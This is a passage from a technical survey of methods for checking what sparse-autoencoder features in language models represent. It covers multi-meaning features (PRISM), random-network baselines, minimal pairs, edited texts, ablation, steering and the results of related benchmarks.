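A narrow corpus can also hide that a feature has several meanings. In a corpus of sports reports, a feature that responds to both chess and funerals will seem to respond only to chess.

When a feature responds to several unrelated concepts, a description of one concept covers only part of what activates the feature in a broad corpus. Suppose a feature responds to five such concepts, all equally common, and to nothing else. A description that names one of them has a specificity of 20% and perfect sensitivity, so its correlation is about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. The five descriptions together would predict the feature perfectly, so the low correlation doesn't show that the feature is noisy. To test them together, a researcher can have each passage rated against all five descriptions and use the highest rating.

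*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for multiple descriptions of a single feature or neuron. For each one, PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the activation range. A small language model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the excerpts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activations in each group and describes the group. The feature probably has one meaning if the five descriptions are similar and several if they differ.

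To test a description, the researchers had a model write ten texts that matched it, then compared activations on these texts with activations on 1,000 random texts. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Units tested | Best rival method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
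| SAE features in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features in Gemma Scope | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column favors PRISM because it uses the best of five PRISM descriptions but only one description from each rival method. With ten test texts per description, the AUC of a useless description varies by about 0.09 around 0.5 if no activations are tied. The best of five useless descriptions would then average about 0.61. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above this, so many of its neurons probably have at least one meaning that PRISM describes well. The 0.71 for Llama is only 0.10 above it, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

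PRISM did not help with SAE features. Kopf and colleagues take this as further evidence that SAE features are no easier to interpret than neurons. Another possible explanation is that PRISM selects excerpts by mean activation over 512 tokens, which works poorly for features active on only a few tokens. The descriptions of Gemma Scope features were also the most alike of any group tested, as one would hope for from an SAE.

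Seven people labelled the groups of excerpts for eight features and rated how similar the labels were, from 0 to 1. For one GPT-2 XL neuron with very mixed excerpts, a person rated the similarity 0.40 and PRISM's own measure gave 0.38. This agreement is encouraging, but eight features are too few to tell how often PRISM would miss a second meaning. PRISM always makes five groups and uses only the top 1% of activations, and other meanings may begin to appear below that level.

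### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Agreement can also come from the text itself, even if the model has learned nothing. Researchers can test for this by training an SAE on a network with random weights and scoring its features as usual. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with a one-layer model whose weights they shuffled, and the automated scores clearly separated its features from those of the trained model.

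Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on larger models. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.) They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
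- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random list of numbers for each token, so that the same word looked different every time

They trained SAEs on several layers of each version and scored 100 random features per SAE with the fuzzing test, in which a model judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the description. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which may be why the 2023 test on a one-layer model gave a clearer result.

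A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of numbers, and an SAE can find that pattern. One feature from a fully random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Features like this are easy to describe, and the description predicts well when they are active. The control network had no such consistent patterns, so it had no features like this.

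Heap and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how far each feature depended on single tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The "Stark" feature has an entropy of 0, and a feature with its activation spread equally over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Features had higher entropy in later layers only in the trained models. In the random models, features with high entropy tended to get low scores. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high scores, as a feature for an abstract concept should have.

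The same could happen with concept ratings. A random network's feature for the token "grief" would agree with grief ratings about as well as a search for the word would. That agreement wouldn't show that the model had learned the concept, even though the feature does respond to text about grief.

The researchers say their results show only that average scores are poor evidence that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, and SAEs may still do so. They also cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, is a relationship between pieces that can't be identified from any single token.

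Matching ratings for a fixed concept should be harder than matching an automated description. In automated scoring, a model writes a new description for every feature, so any feature with a consistent pattern can score well. If the researcher chooses the concept in advance, a random network can score well only if one of its features happens to match that concept. It might have a feature for the word "grief", but it's unlikely to have one for grief in all the ways people express it. Rating varied text, including passages that express the concept without the obvious words, makes this check much stronger.

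The control is also cheap here, because the researcher can reuse the same ratings for the best feature from a random network.

### Random parts in the SAE, and lucky matches

A newer control keeps the trained language model but randomizes part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the directions used to rebuild the model's internal state. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, another kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder's weights at random values.

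They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That conclusion seems right, but the baselines are only partly random. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and a comparison with concept ratings uses only those activations. A decoder kept close to its starting point also has a lot of freedom, since each direction can move by up to 37 degrees. The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for concept ratings, but even there each feature's threshold was learned and the internal states came from a trained model.

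Large SAEs also produce false matches by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features that have nothing to do with grief, and a researcher picks the one whose activations correlate best with 100 ratings. If the activations roughly followed a bell curve, its correlation would be about 0.4. With 10,000 ratings, it would be about 0.04. Sparse activations can make these chance correlations larger. The simplest protection is to choose the feature on one set of passages and report its correlation on another.

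Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by matching concepts to the features of an untrained SAE. The untrained SAE's scores rose steadily as its number of features grew from 128 to 4,096, so they subtract its score from the trained SAE's before comparing SAEs of different sizes. Their matching scores, which use human labels for fixed concepts, fell clearly when they replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one. The swap barely changed a label-free measure of whether the images that most strongly activate each feature resemble one another.

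### Minimal pairs

Controlled text separates concepts by design. A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ only in the concept under test. With two concepts, the researcher can write all four combinations:

| | Funeral | No funeral |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | She wept beside the open grave. | She wept beside the dog's empty basket. |
| No grief | The caterer counted chairs beside the open grave. | The caterer counted chairs beside the stage. |

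The difference between the rows shows the effect of grief, and the difference between the columns shows the effect of funerals. Grief and funerals are uncorrelated across many such sets, so a partial correlation is unnecessary.

The sentences can still differ in other ways. In this table, "wept" appears in both grief sentences and "caterer" in both of the others, so a feature for crying would look like a feature for grief. Each concept therefore needs several wordings. Templates in which only a number changes, such as the Tylenol dose in the emotion study, avoid most of these problems, but they exist for only a few concepts.

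### Removing one concept from real documents

Editing existing documents keeps more of their natural complexity. Dugan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from each of two collections, half written by people and half by AI. For each document, they sampled up to 50 active features. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite one feature's description at a time and asked it to rewrite the document to remove only that feature. This produced about 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites for each set-up.

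They measured the size of the change in a feature's activation relative to its usual level:

$$\frac{|a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}|}{\bar a}$$

where $\bar a$ is the feature's mean activation over the training corpus. If the description is right and the edit is clean, the targeted feature should change a lot and the document's other active features hardly at all. The table gives the averages for features whose descriptions had scored above 0.7 in an earlier automated test.

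| SAE | Peer reviews: targeted / others | General text: targeted / others |
|---|---|---|
| Published SAE for Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.38 / 0.12 |
| The same SAE, trained further on these texts | 0.55 / 0.12 | 0.37 / 0.14 |
| SAE for a model fine-tuned to detect AI text | 0.74 / 0.14 | 0.63 / 0.27 |

The targeted feature changed more than the others in every set-up, which is good evidence that the descriptions usually identify something the features depend on. Without the requirement of a score above 0.7, the gap almost disappeared in one case (0.25 versus 0.22).

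Some concepts are almost impossible to edit out. In general text, a feature described as punctuation, such as full stops and apostrophes, changed by only 0.01 on average, while the other features changed by 0.22. This small change isn't evidence against the description, because a document without full stops would hardly be readable. The word "paper" was much easier to remove from academic reviews. Its feature changed by 1.04, while the others changed by 0.04.

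A small change in activation can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the edit failed to remove the concept. Raters could distinguish these by scoring the rewritten text for the concept. A large change can also mislead, because features can stop activating when a text is merely reworded, as happened in the paraphrase study of GPT-2. A researcher should therefore also have the model reword each passage while keeping the concept. If the feature stops activating after 80% of the removals and 40% of the ordinary paraphrases, only the difference of 40 percentage points is evidence about the concept.

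### Good matches that fail when the concept changes

Klotz and colleagues made the most direct comparison between matching and editing, but with images rather than text. They started with photographs of birds that people had labelled for attributes such as a striped breast, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled for 80 types of object. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird or removed one type of object from a scene. After checks, they kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs of original and edited images for birds, and 2,534 of 9,000 for scenes.

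Each concept had up to three matched features, and counted as detected if at least one of them was active. Let $\delta$ be 1 if an edit switches detection on, −1 if it switches detection off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is

$$\text{average } \delta \text{ for added concepts} - \text{average } \delta \text{ for removed concepts}$$

The maximum score is 2 for birds, because each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 for scenes, because edits only remove objects. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

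SAEs that matched the labels better didn't always respond better to edits. For one common type of SAE, agreement with the bird labels rose with SAE size up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated for birds, but for scenes the correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on the matching method. Larger SAEs have more features to choose from, and some of the extra matches seem to have been to things that merely accompany the concept, like tennis courts and balls.

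Detection also changed for concepts that the edits should not have touched, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but a rate of one in five is high enough to matter for a claim about a single concept. Some of these changes may come from edits that altered more than they should have.

### What edited material loses in realism

Edits often fail in ways that automatic checks miss. People reviewed 3,992 of the edited scenes and rejected 37%. Many of the rejected scenes had passed the automatic check, and most of these still showed part of the object. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that the automatic check had not flagged, reviewers rejected about 11%.

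Classifiers trained on the original photographs performed worse even on the successful edits. Their F1 fell from 0.63 on ordinary scenes to 0.42 on edited ones, and from 0.58 to 0.42 on birds. A feature could likewise respond to traces of the editing. The researchers removed objects from scenes but did not add any, because adding them often gave implausible results, such as a car where a table had been.

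Editing text can cause similar problems. An obituary with the grief removed might read like a satire or a police report, and a feature could respond to the change of genre. It's also hard to remove grief without removing sadness in general, so the edit may change several concepts that nearly always occur together. To help catch these problems, raters who don't know which version is which can judge whether each text reads naturally and which concepts it expresses.

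Minimal pairs also have artificial proportions. Half of the funerals in such a set involve no grief, which is far from true of ordinary text, so the researcher still needs ratings of natural text to estimate specificity. If the researcher makes the pairs by editing passages from the same random sample, the ratings and the edits cover the same material, and the edits show whether each of the feature's correct detections depends on the concept or on its usual surroundings.

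## What interventions show that ratings cannot

Concept ratings, activation predictions and edited text all help to establish what makes a feature active, but they don't show what it does once it is active. To find out, researchers intervene on the feature by changing its activation while the model runs on the same text, and see how the output changes.

### Why activity and effect can differ

Ratings test only an SAE's encoder. A feature's effect on the output depends on how the model's later layers respond to the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$. SAE training does not depend on those layers, so a feature can track a concept even if the model does not use that feature.

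The reverse happens with features that promote particular words, like the one for gendered pronouns, because they must be active before the word appears. Paulo and colleagues found another in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, barely above guessing. They point out that describing such a feature by its inputs means approximating everything the model computes before the feature activates, while its effect may be easy to describe.

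*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is mainly active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Ratings for "business competition" might agree well with its activations, but steering with it to get business advice would promote words about war.

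### Ablation

*Ablation* means setting a feature to zero. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its scores for the possible next tokens.
2. Run it again, but remove the feature's contribution at one token.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and compare the new scores with the old ones.

If the feature's activation is $f(\mathbf{x})$ and the researcher wants it to be $\alpha$, the internal state becomes

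$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}$$

Ablation sets $\alpha$ to 0. This formula keeps the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it directly changes only the one feature.

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and measured how much more likely it was to predict "sad" than "happy" as the next word. Two features had the largest effects on this difference. One is active on text about somebody wanting to be alone, and the other on expressions of sadness.

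Sorting the features by average activation gave a less useful list. Apart from features that were active on the start-of-text marker, the top feature was still the one for wanting to be alone. But of the next two, one responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and the other to the word "alone". Their descriptions fit the prompt perfectly, so a rater would have given both the highest rating.

Ablation needs a separate run for every feature at every token, so the researchers often used a quicker estimate called *attribution* to decide which features to ablate. If $m$ is the difference between the scores for "sad" and "happy", the attribution is

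$$f(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,m$$

This approximation treats the later layers as linear. In the case studies, its estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of ablation.

A model may use a feature even if intervening on it has only a small effect. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may change little. The result also applies only to the prompts and outputs tested. A sadness feature might not affect the next word but still change the tone of a whole reply.

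### Steering

To steer the model, the researcher sets $\alpha$ to some other value, often on every token, and lets the model continue writing. In the 2024 study, the values were multiples of the highest activation recorded for the feature.

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | The model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
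| Errors in code | 3 | The model wrote an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | For code with a misspelt variable, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced |
| Addition in code | 5 | The model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answered 3 |

When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the −5 setting made the model rewrite the function without the mistake. The researchers say this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

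These interventions are good tests of the descriptions because the researchers wrote the descriptions using only text that activates the features, then intervened where the features were inactive. The method did not guarantee that a feature active on mentions of a bridge would make the model talk about one.

But these are also chosen cases, and the table shows only single examples, so we can't tell from it how many of the SAE's millions of features would work as well.

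### Features that respond and features that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) looked at 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they multiplied $\mathbf{d}$ by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into scores for the next token. This technique, the *logit lens*, gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly.

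They then computed two scores. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they steered hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that now ranked highest. If its probability is $p$ and its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is the increase in

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

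Most features did not have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the early layers, output scores were high in the late layers, and both tended to be low in the middle layers.

A feature that was active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at medium strength, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

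The input score measures only whether a feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes, so we can't conclude from it that features which agree with concept ratings have no effect on the output. The "hair" feature, for example, might be active on "she brushed her", just before the word "hair". Its input score would then be 0, even though its activations could agree very well with ratings of whole passages for mentions of hair.

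### Descriptions drawn from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions written from activating text also describe a feature's effects. They compared those descriptions with ones a model wrote from either the feature's logit-lens tokens or the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts.

To test how well a description captures a feature's effect on the output, researchers generated one set of texts by steering with that feature and two more by steering with other features chosen at random. A judge model read all three sets and picked the one that best fit the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

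For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's main internal state, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from activating text, 57% with those from the logit lens and 55% with those from the changed scores. So descriptions from activating text contain some information about a feature's effects, but not much. They were better at predicting which text activates the feature. Combining the methods generally worked best on both tests.

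The researchers also read pairs of descriptions for 100 features, one from activating text and one from the logit lens.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The sample included only descriptions that passed both the input and the output test, so the share with no clear relation would probably be higher in a random sample.

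Output-based descriptions can also help with features that no text in a corpus activates, which concept ratings can't test. The researchers used such descriptions and tokens to build prompts that activated 62% of the supposedly dead features they tried from the main internal state, and 9% of those from the model's MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons). Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker and a single token, though, so they are weak evidence of what would activate these features in ordinary writing.

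The logit lens skips the layers between the feature and the output, and it can't describe a feature whose effect isn't tied to particular words, such as one that tracks position in a text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy.

### Do text-based scores predict steering success?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, made the largest comparison. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they computed two averages:

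- Interpretability: a model wrote descriptions of 1,000 features and used them to predict which held-out passages activated each one.
- Steering: the researchers steered with 100 of these features, and a judge rated the results.

Kendall's $\tau_b$, which measures how consistently the two rankings put pairs of SAEs in the same order, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

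The relationship was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. It was not clearly different from zero among SAEs with 320 or more.

They then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, but $\tau_b$ fell to 0.08, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the fall may be noise, since they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best result.

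These figures compare whole SAEs. An SAE could have a poor average and still contain a fear feature that scores well on both measures. For individual features, Arad and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues, who found a weak negative correlation between description scores and causal effects. A plausible reason is that features for punctuation or common words are easy to predict but give the model no topic to write about.

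Contrast directions can do much better. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. For each emotion vector, they measured the correlation between its activations on the activities and the activities' Elo ratings. They then steered the model with 35 of the vectors on half of the activities.

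The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors, the original correlations predicted the steering effects very well ($r = 0.85$), but the researchers had chosen vectors from both ends of the range, which tends to raise $r$. The original correlations were with the model's choices, not with ratings of text.

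### AxBench and the replies to it

AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues that also tested how well methods detect concepts, has a steering part. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

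so a 0 on any of the three gives 0 overall. Half of the instructions serve to choose the steering strength, and the other half to measure the result.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with a high enough output score. LoRA and LoReFT in the table are finetuning methods that train a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering.

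| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Contrast direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times over the original results. Their own rerun had already improved on those results before any selection, and selection then raised the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Selection also drops concepts whose features score badly, so the last row covers an easier set of concepts than the row for prompting.

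In a reply from May 2026, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) started from labelled natural text, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as detecting a tag if this share passed a threshold. They scored every feature-tag pair by F1, recalculated as if each tag applied to one post in a thousand, and steered with up to 50 of the best pairs per forum.

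On several forums these features did about as well as LoRA, though worse than prompting. The original method also filtered on the output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. So features that agreed best with people's tags usually pushed the model towards those topics, even when nobody had checked their effects first.

This doesn't contradict the weak correlation across 90 SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen took only the best matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features, for tags with at least 50 posts. The result, which surprised the researchers, supports using natural text to find promising features. It doesn't show that a feature with a middling correlation will work for steering.

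*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, picking the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour did not give the best steering. Features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour had comparable effects, so including the features that a concept is split across may help.

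### Where interventions mislead

Most steering sets a feature to a value it never has in ordinary text. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so the −5 setting for code errors never occurs naturally. The extra strength also affects other features. Suppose a feature's highest natural activation is 8, and adding one unit of its direction raises another feature's weighted sum by 0.05. At its natural maximum, the first feature adds 0.4 to that sum, which may not be enough to activate the other feature, but at ten times the maximum it adds 4. Thousands of features overlap slightly, so the output may reflect many of them.

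Very strong steering can also make a feature look clearer than it is, because the effect is easy to describe if the model can only repeat "school". Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, measured by how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from their usual values (the average KL divergence). This seems much fairer than steering every feature at the same multiple of its maximum activation.

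Successful steering shows only that a feature can produce an effect. To show that the model relies on the feature in ordinary text, researchers need to ablate it in passages where it is naturally active.

Open-ended output also needs a judge, which brings back rater error. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to several outputs that matched the concept closely or fully. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each of these mistakes makes it 0 as well. In a small trial, students tended to give higher marks than the judge model on some of the scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Measuring the change in a specific token's probability needs no judge, but it only works for effects that a few tokens can capture.

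Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" but consider it useful for checking that a label holds beyond one dataset. Steering works best for this alongside the tests on text, because each method can miss errors that another would catch.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ratings of natural text | Does the feature's activity rise and fall with the concept in ordinary writing? | A large sample, a rubric and reliable raters | A feature for funerals passes as one for grief |
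| Activation prediction | Does the description let someone predict when the feature is active? | A description and a sample of active and silent passages | A description that is too broad scores well because the sample lacks the text that would expose it |
| Controlled text | Does the activation change when only the concept changes? | Minimal pairs or careful edits, and checks on both | The edit changes something else, or leaves part of the concept in place |
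| Interventions | Does changing the feature change the output as the description suggests? | Access to the model's internal state, a suitable strength and a measure of the output | An extreme value produces an effect that the feature never has in normal use |
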